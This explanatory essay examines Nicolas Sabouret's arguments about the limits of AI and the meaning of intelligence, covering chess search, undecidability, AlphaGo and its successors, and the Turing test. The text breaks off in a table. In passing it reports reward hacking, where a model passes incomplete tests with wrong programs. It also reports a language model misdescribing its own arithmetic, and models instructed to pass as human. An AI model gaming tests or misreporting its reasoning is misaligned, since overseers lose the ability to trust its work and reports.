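# Nicolas Sabouret on the limits of AI and the meaning of "intelligence"

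## Who Nicolas Sabouret is and what they have written about AI

Nicolas Sabouret, a professor of computer science at Université Paris-Saclay in France, researches artificial intelligence (AI) and explains it to general readers in books, talks and interviews. Sabouret argues that AI programs only calculate, and that any intelligence in their results comes from the people who wrote the programs and chose the data. On this view, the public is mistaken when it takes the name "artificial intelligence" literally and expects or fears a machine that thinks.

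### Research and teaching

Sabouret first studied to take the French civil aviation examination. In Université Paris-Saclay's profile *Nicolas Sabouret*, Sabouret attributes the change of plan to a university class on types of programming languages, which showed that computing was "a real science". Sabouret's doctorate was on multi-agent systems, in which several programs, called agents, each follow their own instructions and interact. The aim was to get a running program to explain what it was doing. Sabouret became an associate professor at Université Pierre et Marie Curie in Paris in 2003, and a full professor in 2012 at what is now Paris-Saclay.

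Much of the research since then simulates people. In *Nicolas Sabouret*, a page on the French research archive HAL, Sabouret describes the work as computer simulation of human behaviour, particularly how people reason when they interact with one another or with a machine. A long-running project with the electricity company EDF simulates households' daily lives to predict how much power they will use and when. Other papers describe a virtual coach that shows older adults varying degrees of empathy while encouraging them to exercise, and a virtual medical team whose members make communication mistakes so that real team leaders can practise. Part of this work belongs to affective computing, the study of how computers can detect and imitate emotions and social behaviour. Sabouret took it up in the 2000s, after years of work on rational reasoning, to explore "the irrational part of humans".

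The best-documented example is TARDIS, a European project that Sabouret led. It started in November 2011 and was due to run for three years, according to the University of Augsburg's *TARDIS*, and it produced a job-interview trainer for people aged 18 to 25 at risk of exclusion from work. *Opening Up a Universe of Employment Possibilities*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, describes how the trainer worked. The young person put on a headset, sat in front of a webcam and answered questions from a virtual recruiter. The software estimated the person's feelings from body language and tone of voice, and the recruiter responded with an encouraging comment or a gesture of boredom or annoyance. Trainees could also see when they had looked relaxed or nervous.

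The recruiter seemed bored because someone designed it that way. The plan in CORDIS's *ICT for smart and personalised inclusion* included a tool that would let youth workers write their own interview scenarios and set the recruiters' behaviour without help from a computer scientist. Researchers in this area of AI typically take a theory of how people feel or decide, formalise it and turn it into code, and many titles on Sabouret's publication list mention formal or logical models. The claim that people supply the intelligence comes close to describing this work. It is less obviously true of systems that companies build from enormous quantities of text, and Sabouret's own research gives less direct evidence about those.

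Sabouret has spent as much of their career on teaching as on research. They have taught algorithms, programming, databases and AI to students at all levels, ran a master's degree in AI at Pierre et Marie Curie, and later became director of Paris-Saclay's graduate school of computer science, which covers master's courses and 22 laboratories. They also brought the Pierre et Marie Curie department into the national science festival. A book for the public was a natural next step when AI became front-page news.

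### The books, before and after ChatGPT

Sabouret (2019) wrote *Comprendre l'intelligence artificielle* ("Understanding artificial intelligence") for people with no technical training. The computer scientist and artist Lizete de Assis drew the illustrations. CRC Press published an English version, *Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, in 2020. Sabouret addresses it to adults and adolescents who hear predictions of "a possible apocalypse or Eden on earth" and have no means of judging them. Its 17 chapters go method by method, covering subjects such as chess, reading and Go, and reach "Strong AI" and "Is There Cause for Concern?" only towards the end. The order reflects Sabouret's conviction, present in all of Sabouret's writing for the public, that much of the argument about AI programs would settle down if people knew how they worked.

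Sabouret (2022) states the thesis most compactly in *What Artificial Intelligence Can Do and What It Cannot Do*, a ten-page chapter for a Springer volume on digital platforms. Sabouret argues that computational models, including AI, run into limits, that getting past those limits takes a great deal of human expertise, and that AI systems are therefore "largely made of human intelligence". This claim is partly empirical, since it would weaken if programs came to need less expert help. The word "largely" is also more cautious than some of what Sabouret tells live audiences.

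Sabouret's next book came out of his friendship with the philosopher Laurent Bibard. In 2019 the first book earned Sabouret an invitation to a popular-science event at the business school ESSEC, where Bibard was giving a talk on what characterises human beings. Bibard put into simple words some ideas that Sabouret had struggled to express when answering people who confuse human and artificial intelligence. The two began meeting for coffee every month or two, and eventually Bibard asked why they were not recording their conversations. Both men tell this story in *L'intelligence artificielle n'est pas une question technologique*, Mermet's (2024) review and interview in the bulletin of the French computer science society.

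Bibard and Sabouret (2023), in *L'intelligence artificielle n'est pas une question technologique* ("Artificial intelligence is not a technological question"), start from the position that the problem lies in what people expect of something they made themselves, not in AI as such. According to Mermet, their early examples are companies that, purely to save money, replace human advisers with software that can handle only standard cases. Bibard and Sabouret want to keep a person in any system that makes decisions, because a person can solve new problems and stop stupid or dangerous decisions. They argued for some time over whether to use the term "artificial intelligence" at all. Sabouret told Mermet that the usual line in talks is that there is no intelligence in artificial intelligence, no learning in machine learning and no neuron in neural networks. Mermet, also a computer scientist, thought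 that an open-minded colleague would learn little new from the book but would come away better able to explain AI to everyone else. That seems a fair assessment of all these works, which are written to teach and are original in how they explain AI.

The first book came out before ChatGPT's public release in late 2022. *Comprendre l'intelligence artificielle et les IA génératives* (Sabouret, 2025), the updated second edition, was published on 18 November 2025 and has 240 pages, up from 196. According to the notes to CentraleSupélec's *Academic Writing Center Podcast Episode 1*, it has two chapters on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, that are not in the English version.

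In the introduction to this edition, published by Ellipses in Paris, Sabouret keeps the aim of 2019, which was to demystify people's relationship with AI. Sabouret maintains that AI still bears no resemblance to human intelligence and has no secret plan to enslave humanity. Sabouret sees it as a tool that people must learn to master and protect from misuse, and one whose power to change the world has been clear in the years since 2019. The introduction compares the present excitement to the arrival of the first looms, which some called the devil's machine while others looked forward to clothes that made themselves and an end to work. The truth was somewhere in between. Because the fascination with AI has only grown, Sabouret finds it as urgent as ever to calm the debate. The new edition adds an account of new tools such as ChatGPT, with the aim of sharing some wonder at them as well as an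 understanding of their limits. These tools have not changed Sabouret's thesis, and the introduction offers no new argument for keeping it.

In June 2025, Sabouret and Bibard were guests at a Paris seminar, FMSH's *Artificial intelligence and other terminological lies* (2025), whose organisers were worried about decisions being hidden behind the anonymity of a machine. The CentraleSupélec podcast was released on 21 November 2025, three days after the new edition. In it, Sabouret was relaxed about young people, saying they adapt to AI tools very well and find uses their teachers had not thought of, but saw more difficulty among older people set in their habits. Outgoing's *Conférence : Comprendre l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) lists a public lecture by Sabouret, with questions and a book signing, in Puteaux, outside Paris, on 21 February 2026.

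Sabouret repeatedly compares AlphaGo's victory at the board game Go to a car outrunning a sprinter. In 2016 the Google program beat the champion Lee Sedol and played a move that no human player had anticipated. In the Ellipses edition, Sabouret grants that the machine won at strategic thinking, humanity's favourite ground, but asks whether anyone is surprised when a car beats Usain Bolt over 100 metres. People have always built things to get past their own limits, and AlphaGo is another example. The older Université Paris-Saclay profile makes the same comparison with a Renault 4 and Carl Lewis.

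Comparing a program that wins at Go to a car that outruns a sprinter works well against a common mistake, which is to infer that a machine rivals humans in general because it beat the best human at one thing. The comparison also shows that a machine can reach the same result by quite different means, since a car does not run. A sceptic might reasonably object to using it for more than that, because plenty of people took skill at Go as a sign of a mind, which nobody ever did with sprinting. Treating the two defeats as the same sort of event assumes that calculation is to thought as wheels are to legs, which is the point in dispute. Sabouret needs a separate argument for that assumption, and that argument begins with what a program is.

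### Recipes, programs and language models

An algorithm is a step-by-step method for processing information. In the Ellipses edition, Sabouret compares it to a recipe in which the cook puts eggs into a bowl, mixes them and pours them into a pan. The column addition that children learn at school is also an algorithm, and a child can do it correctly without knowing why it works. To add 346 and 78, the child writes one number under the other with the digits aligned. In the units column, 6 and 8 make 14, so the child writes 4 and carries 1. In the tens, 4, 7 and the carried 1 make 12, so the child writes 2 and carries 1. In the hundreds, 3 and the carried 1 make 4, so the answer is 424.

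An engineer can wire that one recipe into a circuit to make a calculator. Sabouret credits the nineteenth-century inventor Charles Babbage with the idea that led from there to the computer, which was to treat the recipe itself as information. If a machine can read the method as well as the numbers, the same machine can add or multiply, depending on which recipe it is given. A program is an algorithm written in a language that the machine can interpret.

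Writing a program takes more care than writing a recipe for a cook. Sabouret sketches the addition program, only as an illustration: take the last digit of each number, calculate the sum, note its last digit under "sum" and the rest under "carry", then start again one column to the left. Sabouret leaves out the step of adding the carry back in. A human reader supplies the missing step without noticing, but a machine following the steps exactly as written would answer 314.

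In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised machine that reads symbols one at a time from a tape and follows a numbered instruction for each, such as "write 0, move one square left". Turing showed that machines of this kind can carry out any algorithm. Sabouret likens the numbered instructions to an adventure gamebook that sends its reader from page to page, except that the machine follows what is written without making the choices a reader would, such as whether to open a chest.

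Sabouret adopts a definition of AI from Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, who described it as building programs for tasks that humans still do better because the tasks require high-level mental processes such as learning from perception or critical reasoning. Sabouret concludes that people should say "an AI program" and never "an AI". In Sabouret's view, any intelligence involved belongs to the programmer who gave the machine the right instructions.

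There are two broad ways to write such a program. Enssib (2025), the French national library school, cites a UNESCO definition that separates machine learning from automated reasoning, which includes planning, search and knowledge representation. The older term for automated reasoning is symbolic AI, in which people write the rules, logic and search procedure explicitly. A simple example is a route planner that searches a road map for the shortest route.

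In machine learning, one program uses data to produce or adjust another. Sabouret presents this as a consequence of Babbage's idea, since a program is itself information that another program can build or alter. For AlphaGo, Google's engineers wrote a program that used games of Go to produce another program, which picks the move in each position. A machine-learning approach to addition would start from thousands of solved sums and adjust the numbers inside a program until its answers matched, without anyone programming the rule for carrying. Sabouret thinks the word "learning" has caused an immense misunderstanding between researchers and the public, because it suggests that engineers leave programs to manage by themselves. In fact, people choose the data and write the program that does the adjusting, and if either is poor, the result will be poor.

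A language model is a machine-learning system trained to continue text. Delestre, a lecturer at the engineering school INSA Rouen, explains in the slides *Mon utilisation des LLM dans mon métier d'enseignant-chercheur* that the model takes a prompt and proposes a probable next token, which is a word or a piece of one. ChatGPT is an AI system, a product built around such a model. Its makers train the model further and place standing instructions before the user's words to keep the conversation within bounds. AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, also use language models.

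Sabouret's sentence about the machine applying an algorithm that a human wrote describes column addition exactly, but a language model only indirectly. People wrote the model's training program and selected the text, but no one wrote the rules by which the finished model produces each word, and its developers cannot simply look them up.

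## Why Sabouret says calculation and data set limits on AI

Sabouret, a professor at Université Paris-Saclay, thinks that for many problems there is no usable recipe a program could follow to get the exact answer. In a June 2023 interview with the language-learning company Altissia, he said that the scientific difficulty of AI lies in finding a calculation that gives an acceptable result when an exact one is "mathematically impossible". He said this is why there are so many AI techniques, each adapted to its own set of problems.

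Other French computer scientists have described the field in much the same way. Torre (2019), in *Intelligence Artificielle et Algorithmique*, quotes Jean-Louis Laurière's 1986 definition, which says that AI starts where ordinary computing stops, with problems that have no known or reasonable algorithm. Torre takes this to include undecidable problems, which no algorithm can solve correctly in every case, and problems for which every algorithm takes exponential time, so that each small increase in size multiplies the work. Mermet says that the book by Sabouret and Bibard uses the theory of these same two kinds of problem to argue that AI has limits.

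Describing AI as working by approximation is too narrow even for Sabouret's own examples. Programs that find the shortest route on a map or complete a sudoku in a millisecond give exact answers. The description fits harder problems such as chess. Bibard told Mermet how much he liked the clarity of Sabouret's remark that there are more possible games of chess than atoms in the visible universe, which explains why AI approximates.

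### More games than atoms

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, made the estimate behind this comparison. A player typically has about 30 legal moves, so there are roughly 30 × 30, or about 10^3, ways to play a move by White and a reply by Black. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs, and multiplying 10^3 by itself 40 times gives 10^120 possible games. The usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10^80, so there are 10^40 possible games for every atom. Computer scientists call this kind of growth, beyond what any computer could work through, a combinatorial explosion. Shannon imagined a machine that checks one game per microsecond and wrote that it would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. His figure was far too low, as the calculation gives about 3 × 10^106 years.

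Counting games makes chess look harder than it is, because many different games pass through the same position, and a program that stores its results doesn't have to analyze that position twice. *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* describes how Tromp and other programmers arrived at the best count of positions. They drew two million candidate positions at random and, for each one, either found a game that reached it or proved that no game could. About one in 18 was legal, which gives the total in the title.

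That is fewer than the atoms in the Earth, so the comparison with the universe applies to games but not to positions. Time is still a serious obstacle. A machine that had checked 10^18 positions every second since the universe began 13.8 billion years ago (about 4.4 × 10^17 seconds) would have covered roughly 4 × 10^35 positions by now, or one in a billion.

However, a problem is not hard just because it has a huge number of cases. There are more pairs of 41-digit numbers than atoms in the universe, but a child who knows column addition can add any of them. Shannon gives the example of Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing matches from piles. Players can work out who is winning without examining any future moves, by writing the pile sizes in binary, one under the other. If every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Piles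 of 1, 2 and 3 matches give 01, 10 and 11, which have two ones in each column, so the player about to move is losing.

The counting argument therefore also needs the premise that chess has no such shortcut. Shannon thought people would probably never find one, because the rules are so arbitrary and complicated. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein gave some support to this premise by proving that every method of perfect play takes exponentially growing time as the board gets larger. Their theorem doesn't settle the question for the ordinary board, because its size is fixed.

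Even without a formula, a program can solve a game by examining only some of its positions. To prove that White can at least draw, it needs only one good White move in each position it reaches, along with all of Black's replies. Researchers at the University of Alberta solved checkers in 2007 with roughly 10^14 calculations, although the game has about 5 × 10^20 positions, five million times as many. With the same reduction, chess would still require about 200 times as many calculations as the imaginary machine could do, but such reductions tend to be larger in larger games. *Il n'est pas impossible de résoudre le jeu d'échecs* ("It is not impossible to solve chess"), a 2015 article in the French computer science society's bulletin, makes the optimistic case.

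"Mathematically impossible" is too strong for chess. Shannon had already pointed out that the exact answer exists, because every position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw. The only obstacle is the amount of calculation needed to find it.

### Searching part of the tree

Symbolic AI programs handle the combinatorial explosion by searching a few moves ahead and estimating the value of the positions they reach. In Shannon's estimate for chess, a queen counts 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Each badly placed pawn subtracts half a point, and each available move adds a tenth of a point. The value of a position is White's total minus Black's.

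The program lists White's possible moves and Black's replies to each, then scores the resulting positions. Shannon works through a case with three moves for White and three replies to each. Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so each White move is worth the lowest score it can lead to. In the example, those lowest scores are +1, −7 and −6, so White should play the first move. A deeper search keeps alternating between the highest score for White's moves and the lowest for Black's. Shannon warned that a score is meaningless in the middle of an exchange, such as when one player has just taken a queen and the other is about to take one back. The program should therefore keep searching until it reaches a quiet position, and score that.

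By Shannon's figures, each extra pair of chess moves multiplies the work by 1,000, so a computer 1,000 times faster can look only one pair further ahead in the same time. Better algorithms can help more. A program can drop a move as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it, and if it always examined the strongest moves first, it could search about twice as deep with the same effort. Even the most powerful computers imaginable still couldn't solve some problems, as Fast Company Middle East's *A computer scientist explains why even AI has computational limits* points out.

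People supplied everything in Shannon's design, including the point values, the list of weaknesses and the advice about when to stop. Sabouret's claim that the intelligence belongs to the programmer fits this kind of program best.

### A question that no program can always answer

Chess is finite, so a computer could solve it given enough time, but no amount of time is enough to solve an undecidable problem. The standard example is the halting problem, which goes back to Turing's work of 1936. The task is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

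We can easily tell that a program will stop if it counts down from ten and then ends. It is harder to tell with a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. That program stops only if such a number exists, a question the mathematician Christian Goldbach raised in 1742. A perfect halting checker would have settled the question without any built-in facts about prime numbers.

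A short proof shows that no such checker can exist. If somebody had written one, another programmer could use it inside a new program, called Contrary, whose input is the text of any program. Contrary runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text. If the answer is "stops", Contrary runs for ever, and if the answer is "runs for ever", Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of the checker's answer. The checker is wrong about Contrary, so it is not perfect.

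It follows that no program can find every bug in every other program, so "mathematically impossible" is accurate here. Programmers still use automatic checkers, but these either cover only restricted kinds of program or give no verdict in some cases. This is what Sabouret means by an acceptable result.

### The same limits on people

This limit applies to people as well as machines, since neither can examine 10^44 positions. Shannon observed that chess players calculate much as the program does, following a number of variations and judging the positions where they end.

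Whether undecidability also limits people is more contentious. The philosopher John Lucas, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, argued that it does not, because a mathematician can see the truth of statements that a given formal system cannot prove. Most logicians reject this argument. It works only if the mathematician's own reasoning is free of contradictions and the mathematician can know this, and it is hard to see how anyone could. No known person can decide the halting problem in every case, either.

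The limits rule out only perfect answers. Shannon hoped for a program about as strong as a good human player. Today's chess programs still approximate, but they are far stronger than any human. Sabouret accepts this, and said in the 2023 Altissia interview that machines are "absolutely capable of outperforming us on certain tasks".

The argument from computation works well against the idea of an all-knowing machine, and against assuming that an answer is exact because a computer produced it. But it doesn't show how far approximate methods can exceed human performance. Sabouret also tells Mermet that simulating a brain would take an astronomical amount of computing time, but that raises separate questions about what a simulation would have to copy.

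### Programs that write programs

Shannon's points work fairly well because the pieces left on a chessboard are a good guide to who is winning. Go has no such simple measure, and a player has about 250 legal moves at each turn. Nobody managed to write a scoring rule good enough to beat the best professionals, so engineers used machine learning to produce one.

Fleuret (2024), in *Intelligence Artificielle, entre promesses et enjeux*, starts with a much simpler case, predicting blood pressure from age. The training program takes the ages and blood pressures of many people and finds the straight line that fits them best. That line is itself a small program that turns an age into a predicted pressure. Two numbers define it, its slope and its height. Modern models have between 10^5 and 10^11 such numbers, called parameters, according to Fleuret, but the principle is the same.

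Fleuret heads these slides with the claim that AI "programs itself", and puts the verb in quotation marks. Sabouret describes the same process but stresses obedience. In the Ellipses edition, he extends his comparison with an adventure gamebook by supposing that the author tells the reader to rewrite some pages or fill in the blank ones at the end. The book changes only as the author ordered, and an order to replace every "e" with a "w" would end the adventure. An order can also depend on data, such as the first letter of the first object the reader picked up. Bad orders or bad data can therefore make the new pages useless, which is why Sabouret insists that none of it works on its own.

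Sabouret's main example is AlphaGo. Google's engineers spent years on it, and it plays only Go. Such a limit is normal for a machine built for one purpose, such as a racing car. To get a program that plays chess, Sabouret writes, computer scientists would have to modify the program that writes the program, describe the rules of chess and explain how to analyse a chessboard.

Sabouret's account is broadly right but leaves out a good deal. Abiteboul and Cazenave (2016), writing after AlphaGo's 4–1 victory over Lee Sedol, credit several techniques, including deep learning, which adjusts the parameters of many-layered networks, and Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising lines of play and keeps statistics on their outcomes. AlphaGo therefore still searched part of a tree, but used learned estimates instead of Shannon's points. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first trained it to imitate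 the moves in about 30 million positions from human games, then improved it by having versions of it play one another. Sabouret does not mention this second stage, which turned out to be enough without the first.

### Learning without human games

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It began by playing at random. In each position, a search looked ahead and usually found a better move than the network would have picked by itself. Training then adjusted the network to favour the moves the search had found and to predict the winner. Each improvement to the network made the next search better. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

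AlphaZero followed within weeks and used one algorithm to learn chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to Hassabis, in *Far from being just a game, chess has always been a part of me*, it beat the reigning champion chess program after a few hours of training. DeepMind's researchers still had to supply the rules of each game and a way of representing its board, so some of the work on Sabouret's list remained. But they did not have to redesign the learning method for chess or tell the program what makes a good position. Sabouret's passage about adapting AlphaGo, which is still in the 2025 edition, correctly describes the 2016 program but is out of date about its successors.

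In 2019, DeepMind's MuZero also did without the rules that AlphaZero's search had used to work out what position each move would lead to. Instead, it learned from experience to predict what matters for choosing a move, such as the likely result. It matched AlphaZero at all three board games, and the same method learned 57 Atari video games. The game software still supplied the final result and the legal moves in the current position.

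All these programs needed enormous amounts of data, but AlphaGo Zero and its successors generated their own. This was possible because a program can score every attempt at a game exactly, with almost no computation. Most writing can't be scored this way, so language models seemed poorly suited to the same method. In 2025, researchers made the method work for language models on problems whose answers a program can check.

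In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its researchers started with a language model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text and gave it mathematics and programming problems without worked solutions to imitate. Software checked each final answer against the known one, or ran the code on tests, and training strengthened whatever had led to correct results. The model's average score on a 2024 American mathematics competition, with one attempt per question, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

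DeepSeek still needed a supply of problems, but Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, did without one in this stage of training. Their language model made up small programming puzzles, such as predicting a program's output, and then tried to solve them, while a computer ran the code to check. The model earned the most reward for making puzzles that were hard but not impossible for it. It improved at mathematics as well as programming, and overall it did better than comparable models trained with tens of thousands of examples chosen by people.

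After these results, Sabouret's claim about data is weaker than the gamebook comparison suggests. People don't have to supply examples of good play, or even the problems, if they can supply a reliable check. Both language models still depend on the huge amount of text they started from, much of it written by people. People also still choose the task, score and design. Zhao and colleagues chose programs as the subject of the puzzles and decided how to reward them and what would count as a correct answer, just as people set the broad goals of general-purpose models.

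Sabouret's argument is strongest for tasks where no program can check the results. In the 2023 Altissia interview, Sabouret gave historical research as one example and said that experts in the field would have to tell the machine what to do. A historian's judgement of what makes a good explanation is much harder to turn into a score than a win at Go.

Even where a score is available, somebody has to design it correctly, and this is now a large part of what Sabouret calls giving the right instructions. If the tests for a programming problem are incomplete, a model can earn full marks with an incorrect program, and further training will make it more likely to write such programs.

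## What Sabouret means by "intelligence", and whether the name "AI" misleads

Sabouret could accept all these results about machine learning and still deny that the programs are intelligent, because he doesn't think being good at a task makes something intelligent. In the Ellipses edition, he discusses the question using two things that nobody would call intelligent.

Sabouret discusses two examples, an encyclopaedia and a calculator. An encyclopaedia contains the year Moscow was founded, which most people don't know, but that doesn't make it clever or them stupid. Sabouret concludes that intelligence also requires being able to use what you know. Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, must have been very intelligent to work on such hard mathematics. But multiplying 26,534 by 347 would take most of us a few minutes, while a calculator shows 9,207,298 at once.

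The calculator is the weaker example. Cantor is famous for finding a way to compare the sizes of infinite sets, which is nothing like long multiplication. A calculator shows that arithmetic can be done without intelligence, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of the rest of mathematics.

Sabouret then lists what human intelligence includes. People reason from past experience, as a doctor does when diagnosing, and they make decisions in situations that nobody could describe precisely enough for a computer. If the baker says there is no flour left, the customer understands that there will be no bread. People also learn new skills and form new concepts. Above all, they communicate. Someone can tell friends the story of a novel, and the friends will follow it without reading the same words.

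The baker was a good example for most of the history of AI, when programmers would have had to write down that bread needs flour, along with millions of similar facts. In the early 2010s, Hector Levesque and other researchers turned this difficulty into a test. One of its questions is about a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big. A reader knows that "it" means the trophy, and that "it" would mean the suitcase if the last word were "small". By the end of 2019 the best language models got about 90% of these questions right, and today's chatbots have no trouble with the baker example.

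Sabouret could reply that a chatbot only produces the words that someone who understands would use. But this reply is about what happens inside the system rather than what it can do, and to assess it we need to know what Sabouret thinks intelligence is.

Sabouret doesn't define intelligence. When Mermet asked ChatGPT to guess the contents of Sabouret's book with Bibard, its list included a definition of intelligence, and Sabouret replied that they hadn't given one. He added that they were talking about the intelligence of living beings in general, and that he saw a continuity between humans and other animals. If being alive were part of the word's meaning, no machine could be intelligent, whatever it did. Sabouret probably doesn't mean this, because then he wouldn't have needed to explain how the programs work.

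We can often recognise clear cases without a definition, as with the encyclopaedia. In their chapter *IA, quo vadis ?* (2025), the philosopher Andler and the cognitive scientist Khamassi point out that examples of intelligence are enough for us to notice that a computer now plays chess or recommends restaurants. But to know whether some tasks will always be beyond AI systems, we would need a definition, and people don't agree on one.

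### Calculating and thinking

In the 2023 Altissia interview, Sabouret said that intelligence was difficult to define but that one thing was certain: "machines calculate – they do not 'think'". Every computer calculates, but this rules out thinking only if thinking is not itself a kind of calculation, and many of AI's founders believed that it was.

Andler and Khamassi describe two ways of understanding the project of AI's founders. On the more ambitious view, intelligence is what certain information-processing systems produce, and the human brain is the best-known example. A computer that processed information in the right way would have real intelligence, just as synthetic vanillin is the same molecule as the vanillin in a vanilla pod. On the other view, AI only has to get tasks done, and its product is a substitute for intelligence, as chicory is for coffee. Sabouret holds the second view.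 He says we let machines do by calculation what people do with their intelligence, without giving the machines intellectual abilities.

A brain, described at the same level of detail as a computer, only passes electrical and chemical signals between cells, yet people can think. So saying that a machine "only" calculates doesn't show that it can't. A better argument against machine understanding is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he passes out good answers by matching the shapes of the characters to the rules. He understands none of it, so Searle concluded that following rules for symbols can't be enough for understanding. The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that any understanding belongs to the whole. Philosophers still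 disagree about this.

Searle's rulebook was imaginary, but researchers can now look inside real systems. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced the steps by which one of its language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, produced its answers. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated an internal representation of Texas, then used it to reach "Austin". To check, they replaced the pattern for Texas with the one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". So the model had represented a fact that the question didn't mention and used it to find another, much as the customer does with the flour, rather than having simply memorised the sentence.

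The same researchers looked at how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the total while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the 1. This supports a point made by the computer scientist Laurent Simon. In *L'IA est-elle vraiment intelligente ?* (2026), an interview published by the Bordeaux research laboratory LaBRI, he says that people can look inward and give the details of their reasoning, which AI tools still can't do.

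People aren't very good at it either. In a 1970s experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the rightmost pair, but they said they chose it for its quality and denied that its position had influenced them.

Some of the calculation that language models do consists of combining concepts. This doesn't prove that they think, but it makes it harder to rule out thinking on the grounds that "they only calculate".

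### Judging intelligence by results

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence without reference to an agent's internal workings. They collected definitions from psychologists and drew on their common features to conclude that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that receives information and acts, and an environment is whatever it deals with, such as a game or a job.

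One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the best guess is one. But if each coin lands heads 90% of the time, two heads come up in 81% of tosses. A player who notices this and changes their guess will win more, and so counts as more intelligent.

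The full measure adds up an agent's results over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Simple environments therefore count most, but an agent needs to do well in a great many environments to get a high score.

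Nobody can calculate the formula's exact score, because no program can work out K in every case. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor (the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data) to justify giving simple environments more weight. Most of the argument with Sabouret, though, is about the definition in words, which doesn't depend on the weights.

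By this definition too, the encyclopaedia and the calculator have almost no intelligence, because an encyclopaedia does nothing and a calculator does only one thing. AlphaGo would also score very badly outside Go. Legg and Hutter ask whether a library is intelligent and answer, much as Sabouret does, that information has to be usable for some purpose. So Sabouret's examples don't support his view over theirs, since the encyclopaedia could lack intelligence because it can't think or just because it can't do many things.

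The philosopher Ned Block raised a serious objection to any definition of this kind. A machine could hold a conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table that people had filled in beforehand. Legg and Hutter answer that they don't care how a machine gets its results, as long as the results are good. Sabouret's instinct seems better, since the intelligence in the replies would belong to the people who wrote the table.

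However, nobody could build the table. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 possible messages of only 20 tokens, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most would be gibberish, but real messages can be thousands of tokens long. Sabouret uses this combinatorial explosion to explain the limits of AI, but it also means that a system able to answer almost any question must be working out its replies.

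In a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued that current language models already have general intelligence. They say we shouldn't ask more of machines than of people. No person is perfect or competent in every field, and an intelligent being from another planet wouldn't have to think as we do. This argument is persuasive if we judge intelligence by results, and the remaining question is then how wide a range of tasks the models can handle. It won't persuade someone who thinks, as Sabouret does, that intelligence and mere calculation can produce the same results.

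### IQ tests, ELIZA and the Turing test

Sabouret doubts that any existing test could show whether a machine is intelligent. IQ tests cover only a small part of human intelligence, leaving out abilities such as emotional intelligence and artistic creativity, and their scores only compare people with each other. Sabouret also asks whether a machine's score would measure the program, the quality of its data, or the intelligence of the computer scientist who wrote the algorithm.

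Legg and Hutter share the second doubt. Alfred Binet devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905 to assess children with learning problems, and William Stern introduced the intelligence quotient (IQ) in 1912. Under the original formula, a ten-year-old who did as well as a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Today's scores compare a person with a population whose average score is 100, which makes little sense for machines that may be thousands of times better than one another and change every year.

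They also mention a program that could get a respectable IQ score but was nearly useless at anything else. People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, so we can use a short test to estimate abilities it doesn't cover. We can't assume the same of a program, especially one built to pass the test.

Sabouret's other objections are less convincing. He says somebody would have to translate the questions into a form the computer can use, but many current systems accept the same words and pictures that a human candidate would see. He also says the test would measure the programmer's intelligence, but none of AlphaGo's engineers could have beaten Lee Sedol. They deserve the credit for building a program that could, but they didn't have its skill at Go.

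Alan Turing based his 1950 test on a party game in which guests exchange written notes with a man and a woman in separate rooms and try to guess which is the woman. In the version Sabouret describes, a judge types messages to a person and a computer and has to say which is which. Sabouret stresses that the test measures only whether we can tell the two apart, not intelligence.

A program can easily seem human. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, the first chatbot, which looked for keywords and responded with stock phrases. If the user mentioned a mother, ELIZA might ask whether they wanted to talk about their family. If it found no keyword, it could answer a question by asking why the user wanted to know. People still credited it with human qualities, a tendency now known as the ELIZA effect.

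The 2025 Ellipses edition still tells readers that they can quickly get any chatbot to talk nonsense, and that the expert judges of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition, can identify one in fewer than five questions. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) shows that this is out of date, at least for ordinary judges. In the study, 126 students and 158 online participants took turns as judge and as human witness, playing 1,023 games in all. In each game, the judge exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person.

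Some of the language models were given background information and told only to convince the judge that they were human. Others were also told to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

| AI system | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
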